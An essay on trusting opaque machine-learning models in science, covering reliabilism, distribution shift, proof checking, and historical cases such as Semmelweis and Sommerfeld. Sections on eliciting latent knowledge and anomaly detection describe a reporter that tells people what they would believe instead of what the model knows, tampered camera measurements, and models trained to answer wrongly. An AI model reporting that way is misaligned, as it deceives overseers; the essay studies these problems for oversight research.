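Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, defend trust in computer simulations that run through far more steps than any person could check. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts an idea of the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A belief about a simulation's results is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Goldman illustrated his idea with an espresso machine. A reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a bad machine makes a good cup only by luck. People can tell whether a machine is reliable without knowing how it works.

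On Goldman's account, people don't need grounds for thinking the process is reliable, as long as it is. Durán and Formanek do ask researchers for such grounds, because scientists constantly question their own methods. They admit that the checks need checking too, and leave open where this ends. The table lists the kinds of evidence they accept and the difficulty with each when a neural network is used to study an unknown process.

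| Evidence | For a simulation | Difficulty for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Check that the program correctly solves its equations | There are usually no equations to check it against |
| Validation | Compare the results with measurements | Measurements cover only some conditions |
| Robustness | See whether quite different models agree | Models trained on the same data may share a shortcut |
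| History | Look at past successes and failures | Few similar problems have known answers |
| Expert knowledge | Ask specialists | Their theory may be wrong |

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the view to machine learning and explains why accuracy alone isn't enough. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a network to sort about 1,850 ID photos into criminals and non-criminals, and it was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it with random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was genuine. But random labels remove every connection between the photos and the labels, including any shortcut, so this check could not show whether the network had learned differences in faces or, say, in the style of photograph.

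Durán considers the network unreliable because it had no connection to any theory of crime. Besides technical performance, he wants evidence that an algorithm properly implements scientific concepts and theories, and that its results have survived debate among scientists and others. His verdict on the network is surely right, but it depends on what we already know about crime. In a field with no good theory, researchers would have to do without this evidence or reward models for agreeing with a bad theory.

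The philosopher Alex John London made a related argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilizes mood. Treatments based on plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning, until trials showed this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer developed more cancer and died more often if they took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A.

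London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, a careful test of whether something works should count for more than an explanation of why it works. He would allow doctors to use opaque models, but only for the tasks researchers have tested them on. Preferring a less accurate model because people can understand it could lead to deaths.

In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski examine how far the comparison with drugs goes. One difference is that a randomized drug trial is an intervention, while an ordinary accuracy test only compares a model's answers with records. To get the same kind of evidence, researchers would have to let some randomly chosen doctors use the model and see whether their patients did better. London recommends comparing models with standard care by their effects on patients. But such a trial would show only that using the model helps,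 so a model that diagnosed lung disease from the patient's posture could pass it.

### When conditions change

A good record supports the next prediction only if the next case resembles the earlier ones. Suppose a model makes no errors on 1,000 randomly chosen patients at one hospital. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of no errors would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. So the error rate for patients like these is probably below 0.3%. Suppose also that 20% of the patients at another hospital are of a kind the first hospital never sees. The first hospital's record puts no limit on the error rate among those patients, so the overall error rate at the second hospital could be anywhere from zero to slightly over 20%.

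The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996 for this kind of reason. Its engineers had reused guidance software that worked well on Ariane 4. The software converted a number representing horizontal speed into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767, and the new rocket's flight path produced a larger number. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) describes a network that stood in for part of a climate model. It was accurate in tests but failed when the sea surface warmed by more than 4°C, which limits its use for studying warming.

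With neural networks, it can also be hard to tell which cases are similar. Michael Alcorn and colleagues reported in 2019 that a vision system recognized vehicles in their usual positions but misclassified 97% of possible poses. It labeled an overturned school bus a snowplow. That system's reliability depends on which poses we include, and Buijsman and Durán acknowledge that computational reliabilism doesn't settle which range of cases to use. Schuster and Boge similarly find it unclear how to judge whether tests are numerous and varied enough.

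The fullest reply is Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025), which responds to the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Humphreys argued that a single grave error can be enough to stop us from calling an algorithm reliable, however rare such errors are. Durán's main answer is that reliability depends on the conditions of use. A face recognition program that measures the mouth may be reliable for bare faces and unreliable for people in surgical masks. When masks become common, we should suspend our trust in the program until the masks come off or someone adapts the method, but we don't have to conclude that it was never reliable. If a grave error recurs when we run the program again under the same conditions, it probably wasn't bad luck, and we should look for better evidence of reliability.

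This advice is sensible for masks because everyone can see that a mask covers the mouth. In an unfamiliar science, researchers may not know which changes matter, and therefore when to suspend their trust. In one of Durán's own examples, a program that looks for misuse of prescription drugs flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name, which nobody had thought to check for. Durán relies on the wider community to catch such oversights, but its scrutiny tends to come after the error.

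We can therefore use reliability to decide whether to believe a model's next prediction, within a range of conditions that someone has to specify. Oh and Jin accepted that reliability can do this. A model that uses a shortcut can still be reliable, provided the shortcut holds throughout that range.

### Evidence that links a model to the world

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, asks when an opaque model can help people understand a phenomenon, not just believe the model's predictions. She argues that the main obstacle is link uncertainty, her term for a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

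She starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coins sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves whenever fewer than 30% of its neighbors are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated, so mild preferences could be enough to segregate a city. Following the path of every coin would not show whether mild preferences actually do this, because that depends on real people. Even limited evidence about them came only from later surveys.

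Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque.

| What the network predicts | Evidence for the link | What people can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, from photographs of moles | Strong, since doctors already judge moles by appearance | Why a particular mole needs a biopsy |
| 78 diseases, from medical records | Partial | Which correlations are worth investigating |
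| Sexual orientation, from dating-site photographs | Very weak | Almost nothing about its origins |

The network in the second row, Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 people. It had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine checkups, so having had the test reveals little about a patient. This suggests that for other diseases the network was partly relying on doctors' decisions to order tests.

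Given five photographs of each person, the third network correctly identified which of two men was gay 91% of the time, and which of two women 83% of the time. Its developers saw this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and face shape. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which that theory does not explain.

The comparison with Schelling has a gap. We know what rule his coins follow because he wrote it, so we know what to look for in real cities. As Buijsman and Durán report, the philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that a neural network gives us no such rule. Good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer doesn't show that a particular network uses the mole, and the skin cancer program was partly using surgical ink. Sullivan has since written that the higher-level features a model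 relies on matter, rather than the details of its workings. Researchers would still have to find those features, and attribution maps are an uncertain way to do it.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, disagrees with Sullivan about what prevents understanding. Unlike Schelling's board, these networks learn from real data, so they already have an empirical connection to the world. Jensen argues that people lack understanding because they don't know which causal mechanisms produce the correlations the networks find, and calls this "mechanism uncertainty". She would treat the networks as phenomenological models, which capture regularities without explaining them, much as a tide table can be accurate without any reference to the moon.

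Jensen's description fits scientific discovery better. Sullivan's standard is based on how much independent evidence connects what the model uses to the phenomenon, and researchers can add to that evidence gradually, for example with clinical trials. However, much of that evidence is about causes. The standard works best for moles, which doctors already know a good deal about. In a new field, researchers who apply it mostly learn that they have experiments to do.

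### A proof anyone can check

Mathematicians can accept a theorem without knowing the track record of the person who proved it, because they can check the proof. Software can now do the checking. In a language such as Lean, the author writes every definition and step formally, and a small program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is the same whether the author found the proof by insight, by trial and error or by a method nobody understands.

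Suppose an AI model finds a new quantum attack on lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and lattice cryptography protects messages with problems about these grids that seem too hard to solve, even for quantum computers. The model writes a proof that its attack solves one of these problems for certain structured lattices, and the proof checker Lean accepts the proof.

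The theorem might be that the attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time. For a problem of size *n* = 1,024, an exponential-time method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs 2¹⁰²⁴, while a quasi-polynomial one that takes *n* to the power log₂*n* needs 1,024¹⁰, or 2¹⁰⁰.

The model may have found the attack through a misleading analogy that happened to work. The theorem would still be true, and a cryptographer who doubted it could run the checker herself. The proof is a reason anyone can use, and it is separate from the process in the model that produced it. The model's own reason might still matter to someone deciding whether to trust its next unproved conjecture.

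People have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, because Lean would also accept a proof of a slightly different theorem. A theorem about an algorithm doesn't by itself show that anyone's security is at risk. For example, an algorithm might take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is far more than any computer can carry out. Two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattices, but an attack on one kind of lattice problem would not necessarily break them. How soon somebody could build a large enough quantum computer is an engineering question that a Lean proof can't settle.

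A proof shows what follows from its premises, but in empirical science the doubt is usually about the premises themselves. Mendel's theory and McCormick's silly rival imply the same ratio of peas in the first cross. The proof checker Lean would accept both derivations, and only another cross can show which premises are true of peas.

Proofs can still help with parts of an empirical question. It may be possible to prove that a particular network's answer never changes when someone alters the corner of an X-ray film, which would show that it does not use a marker there. But the proof would not show whether the corner contains anything relevant to the disease, because that depends on how hospitals make films and what the disease does to the body. A checkable proof shows only that a conclusion follows, which is enough for a theorem.

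### What a model has found and what it reports

A model might contain information that people lack, but never report it. In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, called the task of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge". ARC's example was a diamond in a vault. One network predicts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. A second network, the reporter, reads the first network's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

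People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer. They want it to translate what the first network has found, but it could instead learn to predict what a person watching the camera would believe.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Translating reporter | Reporter that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it | Empty stand | No | No |
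| A thief took it and put a picture in front of the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, where people can't correct the mistake because they would misread the picture too. If such cases were in the training data, people would label them "yes", and training would favor the wrong reporter. Similarly, a network trained to reproduce radiologists' grades could detect other painful damage in a knee and still output the grade a radiologist would give.

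This makes human agreement a risky training target even when the model has found the truth. ARC considered several remedies, such as favoring the simplest reporter, and looked for a case where each would fail. That preference fails if imitating a person is simpler than translating the network's unfamiliar way of representing the world. In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for better ideas and rewarded 32 of 197 proposals, but the general problem remained open.

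### Whether the reason is the usual one

In November 2022, Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which does without the reporter. Researchers begin with cases they trust, such as days when guards inspected the vault and found the diamond. They look for an explanation of why, in those cases, the network predicts that the camera will show a diamond. They flag a new case if they can explain the network's predictions in the trusted cases without also explaining its prediction in the new one.

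People don't have to be able to read the explanation. Christiano had in mind something like a less strict proof, which treats quantities as independent until there is an argument that they are connected. Suppose two signals inside a network are each on in 30% of trusted cases, and the network predicts a diamond only when both are on. If the signals were independent, this would happen in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases. If it actually happens in 30%, the explanation has to include a connection, for example that the real diamond switches on both. In a new case, a picture might switch on both signals in some other way. The network would still predict a diamond, but the explanation wouldn't cover that prediction.

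This would help with the main weakness of a track record, because researchers could extend their trust from the cases they had checked to new ones where the network's answer has the same explanation, even if the cases look quite different. But the method only checks whether a reason is usual, and a usual reason can be wrong. If a network diagnosed every patient in the checked cases from posture, posture would be the usual reason, and the method would raise no alarm. It would also raise none if nurses later began positioning patients differently and posture no longer indicated the disease, because the network would still be computing its answer in the usual way. Yet it might raise an alarm when a network correctly recognized a rare sign of illness for the first time.

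It can also be hard to see that the reason has changed. A simple test for prime numbers divides 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* and outputs "prime" if the remainder is 1. By Fermat's little theorem, every odd prime passes. But 341 also passes, although it equals 11 × 31. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 = 3 × 341 + 1, dividing 2¹⁰ by 341 leaves a remainder of 1, and so does dividing 2³⁴⁰, which is (2¹⁰)³⁴. The program performs the same kinds of steps for 341 as for the prime 347. To flag 341, a detector would have to detect that the usual explanation for passing, that the number is prime, doesn't apply.

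In 2024, Christiano and three colleagues proved a limit on a related task. An attacker alters a function so that it gives a different answer on one secret, randomly chosen input, and a defender must recognize that input when it arrives. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can succeed for all programs of moderate size, because an attacker can scramble the program so thoroughly that the defender can't recognize the input. Defenders can succeed for some simpler kinds of function, such as decision trees. Ordinary training may not produce such well-scrambled programs, so a method that works on real networks is still possible.

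### Progress by 2026

In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Simple detectors applied to the models' internal activity could often recover the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one. The detectors did less well on questions harder than those they were trained on, and such questions matter most for eliciting knowledge people don't have. A separate detector for unusual internal activity distinguished the untruthful cases with a score of 0.95, where guessing would score 0.5.

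The researchers had built in the second way of answering and attached it to an obvious cue, Bob, so the anomaly detector may partly have been detecting the cue. It also measured only how unusual the activity was and did not explain the normal cases, which Christiano had proposed doing. The same year, Fabien Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, built four tests in which a model has to tell real outcomes from tampered measurements. Their methods beat simple alternatives on most of the tests but were far from perfect.

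Complete explanations of large networks would be the most direct basis for Christiano's method, but no one can yet produce them. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has had more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such translations in monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Checking a translation raises ARC's problem again, since people can confirm it directly only where they have another way to find out what is true.

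## Cases in which the mechanism was found later

People often have a correct result before they know the mechanism. When scientists find the mechanism later, we can ask what the causal, counterfactual and human-agreement criteria would have implied at the time and whether those conclusions held up.

### Semmelweis and childbed fever

In the early 1840s, childbed fever, an infection that follows childbirth, killed about one in nine women in the First Clinic of Vienna's General Hospital. The clinic's doctors and medical students also dissected corpses. The Second Clinic trained midwives, who did no dissections, and about a third as many women died there. Ignaz Semmelweis was the First Clinic's assistant physician. In March 1847 a colleague of his died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed much the same damage as the women's. Semmelweis concluded that doctors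 were carrying "cadaverous particles" to the women on their hands. In mid-May he made everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the First Clinic's mortality from his records.

| Period | Deaths | Women admitted | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 to October 1846 | 2,117 | 18,793 | 11.3% |
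| November 1846 to March 1847 | 75 | 1,523 | 4.9% |
| April 1847 | 57 | 312 | 18.3% |
| May 1847, washing begins | 36 | 294 | 12.2% |
| June 1847 to February 1849 | 122 | 6,189 | 2.0% |

Deaths had already fallen in the winter before the washing began, but this doesn't necessarily count against Semmelweis. Another doctor held his post that winter, and that doctor and his students rarely did autopsies. Deaths rose again when Semmelweis, who did autopsies regularly, came back. In 1848, the only full year of washing under him, mortality was 1.3% in both clinics.

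The hospital had sometimes moved dying women to other wards, where their deaths did not count against the clinic. Stang and colleagues calculate that such transfers could have produced the low figure for 1848 only if the First Clinic had moved about 360 dying women in a year when it recorded 45 deaths. They consider that unrealistic.

The authorities had also tried swapping the two clinics' wards. A visiting doctor reported that the deaths moved with the First Clinic to its new rooms (translated in Kadar and Croft, 2020, *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*). So the danger apparently came from what the staff did, not from the building or its air.

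Unwashed hands were therefore a right reason to expect the fever by the causal criterion, and that judgment has held. What was on the hands is a separate question. Scholl (2012), in *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case*, points out that mortality would also have fallen if traces of chlorine cured the fever and the matter from corpses was harmless. Semmelweis tried to settle this by putting infected material into the wombs of nine rabbits. Seven developed damage like the women's, but he used far more material than a hand would carry and, as far as anyone knows, had no untreated rabbits for comparison.

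Within months, the counterfactual criterion showed that Semmelweis was wrong to think the danger came only from corpses. If he had been right, doctors who washed after leaving the dissecting room would not have spread the fever. But in October 1847 a woman with an infected cancer of the womb was in the first bed on the doctors' rounds, and 11 of the 12 women they examined after her developed the fever. Semmelweis then required washing before every examination and widened his theory to include decaying matter from living patients. About 30 years later, Louis Pasteur grew streptococcus bacteria from the blood of a woman with childbed fever.

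### How much the missing mechanism mattered

Most experts rejected Semmelweis's reason, so it failed the human-agreement criterion. *Why did doctors refuse to wash their hands?* (Klingvall, 2025) gives the usual explanation, that invisible particles from corpses seemed a strange cause because nobody yet had the germ theory. This explains one objection, from a Copenhagen professor named Levy, who argued that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails could not kill a patient. His argument is sensible for a poison but not for bacteria, which multiply.

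Levy also objected that mortality might simply be fluctuating, and Kadar and Croft think this objection mattered most. In 1850 a Paris medical journal accepted that mortality had fallen but wrote that this "could be due to a completely different circumstance". The worry was reasonable, since monthly mortality had ranged from under 1% to over 22% in 1841 alone. The first published report gave more reason for doubt by comparing the months of washing with only April and May 1847, two very bad months. The objection became much weaker once mortality had stayed low for 21 months.

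Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, blame deference to authority, doctors' reluctance to accept responsibility for the deaths, and the early publication of weak results. They suggest that doctors might have accepted washing as a "black box procedure" if Semmelweis's supporters had presented it without the theory. In *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (2013), the philosopher Dana Tulodziecki argues that Semmelweis reasoned less well than his admirers believe. Kadar and Croft reject part of her account, saying that he never published the early version of the theory she attributes to him.

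Events after Semmelweis left suggest that doctors objected more to his theory than to the washing. His successor, Carl Braun, listed 30 possible causes of childbed fever and put infection from corpses 28th. Yet Jadraque and Carter (2017), in *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract*, find that mortality stayed low under Braun. Between April 1849 and December 1853, there were 66 more deaths than expected at Semmelweis's rate, whereas a return to the 1846 rate would have meant about 2,208 more. They infer that Braun kept the washing but rejected Semmelweis's claim that the fever had only one cause.

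Lynøe and colleagues say that the clinic's staff washed their hands only half-heartedly, and that mortality reached 9.1% in 1854. Since Jadraque and Carter's figures stop in 1853, both accounts could be right about different years. Either way, the lack of a mechanism explains the resistance to Semmelweis's theory better than the resistance to his results.

### Sewers built to remove smells

The miasma theory had the opposite history. Experts accepted it, but it was wrong. In 1858 the stench of the Thames, known as the "Great Stink", pushed Parliament to pay for the engineer Joseph Bazalgette's sewers. According to the Museum of London's *Disease X*, London built nearly 2,000 km of sewers over the next 20 years and has had no major cholera outbreak since 1866. *Death and miasma in Victorian London* adds that the 1866 outbreak struck an area that the new system did not yet protect.

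The sewers were meant to remove bad air, but they also carried sewage away from the drinking water. An earlier reform had done only the first, with bad results. In the 1840s London required houses to drain into the existing sewers and abolished more than 30,000 cesspits within six years. This moved filth from people's homes into the Thames, where water companies drew their supply.

So in 1850 it was not enough to know that clearing away sewage would help. As with total cholesterol, the effect depended on how people did it. Those who believed the miasma theory had little reason to worry about sewage in a river unless it smelled, whereas a theory of contaminated water would have given them reason to worry at once.

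In 1854, the physician John Snow found a way to separate the effects of air and water on cholera. Two companies supplied water to the same streets of south London. The Lambeth company had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall company had not. In the first seven weeks of that year's epidemic, Snow counted about 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses among Southwark and Vauxhall's customers and 37 among Lambeth's. Smell could not explain the difference, because both groups breathed the same air. Officials had not accepted Snow's explanation when he died in 1858, but the outbreak of 1866 helped to persuade them.

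### Sommerfeld's formula

Hydrogen gives off light of particular colors, and a good spectroscope shows that some of its lines are really several lines very close together. This is its fine structure. In Niels Bohr's theory of 1913, an electron circles the nucleus in one of a set of permitted orbits, numbered *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives off light when it drops to a lower one. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld added elliptical orbits and Einstein's relativity. An electron in a long, thin ellipse moves very fast near the nucleus, so relativity changes its energy more. To a close approximation, the change is

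Δ*E* = −(*A*/*n*⁴)(*n*/*k* − ¾)

Here *A* is about 0.00072 electronvolts, and *k* is a whole number from 1 to *n* that is smaller for thinner ellipses. When *n* is 2, the bracket is 1.25 for *k* = 1 and 0.25 for *k* = 2, so the level splits into two levels separated by *A*/16, or about 45 millionths of an electronvolt. The formula also implies that the splitting is 16 times as large in ionized helium, whose nucleus has twice the charge. Friedrich Paschen's measurements that year agreed with it.

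Physicists now think that electrons have no such orbits. Paul Dirac's 1928 theory describes the electron with a wave equation that includes its spin, a built-in property similar to rotation that Sommerfeld did not know about. Yet the equation gives exactly Sommerfeld's energies, with *k* replaced by *j* + ½, where *j* measures the electron's total rotation, including spin.

The agreement depends on two mistakes canceling, so correcting only the false idea of orbits would have made the prediction worse. If we replace the orbits with waves but leave out spin, *k* becomes *l* + ½, where *l* is 0 or 1 when *n* is 2. The fraction *n*/*k* is then 4 or 4/3 instead of 2 or 1, and the splitting is 8/3 times the correct value.

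Changing the charge of the nucleus was a kind of counterfactual test, and Sommerfeld's theory passed it, but the theory was less accurate about which lines should appear. His rules allowed *k* to change only by 1, which gives three closely spaced lines when electrons drop from *n* = 3 to *n* = 2. Dirac's theory allows five, a difference that a test of the energies alone would not have revealed.

### Race from X-rays

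In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that neural networks could predict a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which radiologists cannot do. The networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, including on X-rays from hospitals not represented in their training data.

The researchers then tried to find out how the networks predicted race. Body mass index predicted it with a score of only 0.55, and the patients' diseases and breast density each scored 0.61. Clipping the brightest parts of the films to hide differences in bone density had little effect on the networks' performance. The networks also predicted race well when the researchers filtered out either fine detail or broad shapes, even on some films in which people could no longer make out a chest.

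These tests are good evidence against each of those explanations on its own, but they cannot exclude a combination of weak clues or a clue that nobody thought of. In 2024 William Lotter found one such clue in two large collections of chest X-rays, where the way hospitals took and processed the films influenced the networks' estimates of race. The estimates shifted when he simulated changes in the contrast and in how much of the body the film showed. Adjusting for such differences, without using the patients' race, also reduced a known tendency of diagnostic networks to miss disease in some groups. These differences account for part of the signal, but nobody has shown that they account for all of it.

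The contrast setting may be more than a shortcut, even though it has nothing to do with the patient's body, because race is a social category and the outcome here is patients' self-reported race. If hospitals more often X-ray one group in bed with a portable machine, the look of those films is partly an effect of how society treats that group. Like the chest tube, it is a real effect that will stop being informative when practice changes. The networks' reason may therefore have several parts, some of which hold in more places than others.

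### Sex from photographs of the retina

In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network trained on data from 284,335 patients could identify a person's sex from a photograph of the retina with a score of 0.97. Attribution maps highlighted the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), the blood vessels and the macula, but also the rest of the retina, so they ruled out very little.

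In 2023 Parsa Delavari and colleagues turned this kind of signal into named features. They trained their own network, studied pictures of what influenced it, and listed 14 guesses about how men's and women's retinas differ. Nine of the differences were statistically significant on a new set of photographs, and five of those held up on another new set. Men's retinas had a longer network of blood vessels, with more branches and branching points. Vessels covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

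The repeat test was worthwhile because, with 14 guesses and the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 51% chance of at least one false positive if every guess is wrong and the tests are independent. After the repeat, it is unlikely that all five are accidents. But they are not five separate discoveries, because a longer network of vessels usually has more branches and covers more of the retina.

Delavari and colleagues then taught the features to 26 eye doctors. Beforehand, the doctors did no better than chance at telling men's retinas from women's, and afterwards they did much better. If these doctors had been asked in 2018 whether the network had a good reason, they could only have said that they saw none. Their agreement came after the evidence and added little to it. It is still unclear why the retinas differ, so the mechanism has been only partly found.

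### Newer models

In 2025 Denise Catacutan, Jon Stokes and colleagues described enterololin, a compound that kills a narrow range of gut bacteria. Predictions from DiffDock, a model of how molecules attach to proteins, suggested that enterololin blocks LolCDE, a group of proteins that bacteria use to move fatty proteins to their outer membrane.

The researchers treated DiffDock's prediction only as a hypothesis, which was wise because related models did badly on altered binding sites. They grew *E. coli* until some became resistant to the drug, and found the mutations in the genes for LolCDE. They also reduced the bacteria's production of these proteins and recorded which genes the drug switched on and off. All three experiments pointed to LolCDE as the target. The claim no longer depends on how DiffDock works, because the evidence for it now comes from experiments on bacteria.

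In a case from January 2026, Goodfire and the company Prima Mente examined a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. They found that it relied largely on the lengths of the fragments. A simple classifier built from those lengths also worked on a separate group of patients, so the link is less likely to be an accident of the first dataset. But the result does not show how the disease would change fragment length, which also depends on how laboratories handle blood samples.

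### The verdicts compared

| Proposed reason | Causal criterion | Counterfactual criterion | Human-agreement criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter from corpses on doctors' hands | Passed, but the cause proved to be bacteria from many sources | Passed at first, failed in October 1847 | Failed; later reversed for the broader theory |
| Bad smells from sewage | Seemed to pass; later reversed | No clear test until 1854, then failed | Passed; later reversed |
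| Sommerfeld's orbits | Seemed to pass; later reversed | Passed for the energies, which held; failed for the number of lines | Passed; later reversed |
| Whatever shows race on an X-ray | Fails, as any sign on an image does | Passed for several suspected clues, failed later for image settings | Failed; still open |
| Whatever shows sex in the retina | Fails, as any sign on an image does | Nobody knew what to change in 2018; still largely open | Failed; doctors later learned some features |

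The human-agreement criterion did badly here, but these cases are famous partly because experts were wrong, so the table doesn't show how often experts are wrong in general. The causal criterion gives a useless result in the last two rows unless we also accept reliable effects, as we had to for the blood test.

The verdicts that lasted were narrow, and most came from changing something and observing the effect. Washing hands reduced deaths, and Sommerfeld's energies were right for ionized helium as well as hydrogen. The verdicts that did not last were about the mechanisms behind those results.

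### From a feature to an accepted reason

Taken together, the cases suggest the following steps.

1. Check that the signal holds on data from other places.
2. Test the explanations that people already suspect, such as bone density, and look for combinations of them.
3. Describe the feature in a way that lets people measure it without the model.
4. Measure it on new data, and repeat the test for whatever survives.
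5. Alter the feature in the model's input to see whether the model really uses it.
6. Change the feature in the world, or find a place where it has changed, while the rival explanations stay the same.
7. Look for evidence of how the feature and the outcome are connected that does not come from the model.

The order of the steps is not fixed. Semmelweis had doctors wash their hands before he knew what was on them, and Snow linked cholera to water without knowing what was in it. The work on race has reached the second step and part of the fifth. Delavari and colleagues completed the fourth step, but a network may not use the features that people find by looking at its maps. The sixth step is hard for sex because researchers cannot assign it, though they could photograph people's retinas before and after hormone treatment.

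Finding a named feature that predicts as well as the model does not establish the mechanism either. In 2018, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a network to predict where aftershocks follow a large earthquake, and it achieved an AUC of 0.85. A few simple measures of stress in the rock closely reproduced its predictions, which suggested a physical explanation. The next year, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo got about the same score from a two-parameter formula that could replace stress with distance from the fault and how far the fault had slipped. Both descriptions fit, so the aftershock map did not identify the mechanism.

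The third and seventh steps need ideas from outside the model. In *Strong Novelty Regained*, Champion discusses the philosopher Florian Boge's argument that people can use what a network has learned to understand a mechanism only if they already have concepts for the network's inputs and outputs and enough background knowledge to connect them. Boge thinks that in a very new field, this understanding may have to wait for somebody with an unusual idea. Champion agrees that concepts matter but denies that starting with old concepts prevents people from forming new ones. For example, the label "aftershock" only marks where the ground shook and doesn't specify how a large earthquake produces later ones.

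It helps if the model predicts a quantity that can be measured. Gross, in *The Explanatory Role of Machine Learning in Molecular Biology*, describes work on microRNAs, short molecules that reduce a gene's expression by binding to its messenger RNA. A neural network predicts how strongly a microRNA binds to a given site, and ordinary biochemical equations then give the effect on the gene. A laboratory can measure the binding directly, so researchers can check the network's predictions without interpreting its inner workings.

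### Whether a later theory settles which parts were right

In each historical case, we used a later theory to judge an earlier reason. We know that the smell was a shortcut because we accept germ theory, and that the orbits were wrong because we accept quantum mechanics. The philosopher Larry Laudan pointed out in 1981 that many theories succeeded for a time and then turned out to be false, including the theory that light travels through an invisible ether. The theories we now use to judge earlier reasons may also turn out to be false.

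Dirac's equation implies that two of hydrogen's *n* = 2 states have exactly the same energy. In 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford found a gap between them, equal to about a tenth of the fine-structure splitting. Physicists needed a further theory, quantum electrodynamics, to explain the gap.

Philosophers who believe that success is a sign of truth have replied by dividing theories into parts. In 1993, Philip Kitcher distinguished a theory's working posits, the assumptions that produce its successful predictions, from assumptions that don't contribute to those predictions. Stathis Psillos defended a similar view in 1999. If success justifies belief only in the working posits, a false theory's success can be explained as long as those posits were roughly true.

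Vickers (2016), in *Understanding the selective realist defence against the PMI*, adds that an assumption can contribute to a successful prediction and still not deserve belief. Suppose a doctor thinks you have an adenovirus and correctly predicts how your cold will develop, but you have a different cold virus. She used her false belief, but the prediction needed only its implication that you had some cold virus. Vickers treats Bohr's successful prediction of the light from ionized helium in the same way. Bohr assumed that the electron follows particular orbits, but his calculation needed just the weaker assumption that it can have only particular energies, which physicists still accept.

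Semmelweis's reason can be weakened in the same way. He believed that washing removed matter from corpses, but he could have explained his results with the weaker claim that it removed something harmful. That claim still held after the case of the cancer patient and the discovery of bacteria. An even weaker claim is that washing in chlorine reduces deaths, which would be true even if chlorine cured the disease instead of removing its cause. But each weaker claim also contains less information. A midwife infected many women by washing them with one dirty sponge, and someone who believed only that chlorinated hands save lives would have had no reason to worry about the sponge.

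It is harder to argue that Sommerfeld's formula was right for the right reasons. In 2012 Vickers thought that the truth of its assumptions almost certainly could not explain its success. By 2020 he had changed his mind, arguing that enough of its mathematical structure carries over to Dirac's theory to explain that success. Even if he is right, nobody could have identified that structure in 1916.

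Kyle Stanford objects more generally that if we can recognize the working posits only after a new theory arrives, we cannot use them to decide what to believe now. The philosopher John Norton agrees in *Realism* that there seems to be no way to identify a theory's indispensable parts when someone first proposes it, and thinks it can be difficult even in retrospect. Vickers replies that we can often see in advance that an assumption is stronger than a prediction requires. That helps us decide what to doubt, but we still don't know which of the remaining assumptions are true.

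Tulodziecki supports the objection with the zymotic theory, a nineteenth-century view of disease closely related to miasma. In *Abandoning the Realism Debate* she argues that the theory was highly successful although it had hardly anything in common with the germ theory, and that no stable parts of it carried over. In *Against Selective Realism(s)* (2017) she uses it against even the newest attempts to save the working parts of old theories. A vague claim did survive, such as that something in filth makes people ill, and a defender could point to it, but it is too vague to use in deciding where London should put its sewage.

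None of this makes the right reason undefined in general. Laudan argues that theories we had good grounds to believe turned out to be false, and a theory can be false only if the world differs from what it says. He can take that premise from his opponents without accepting it himself, so his argument does not prove that there is a true mechanism, but it gives no reason to deny one. It does threaten our confidence in any verdict that depends on a theory, including the verdict that smell was a shortcut.

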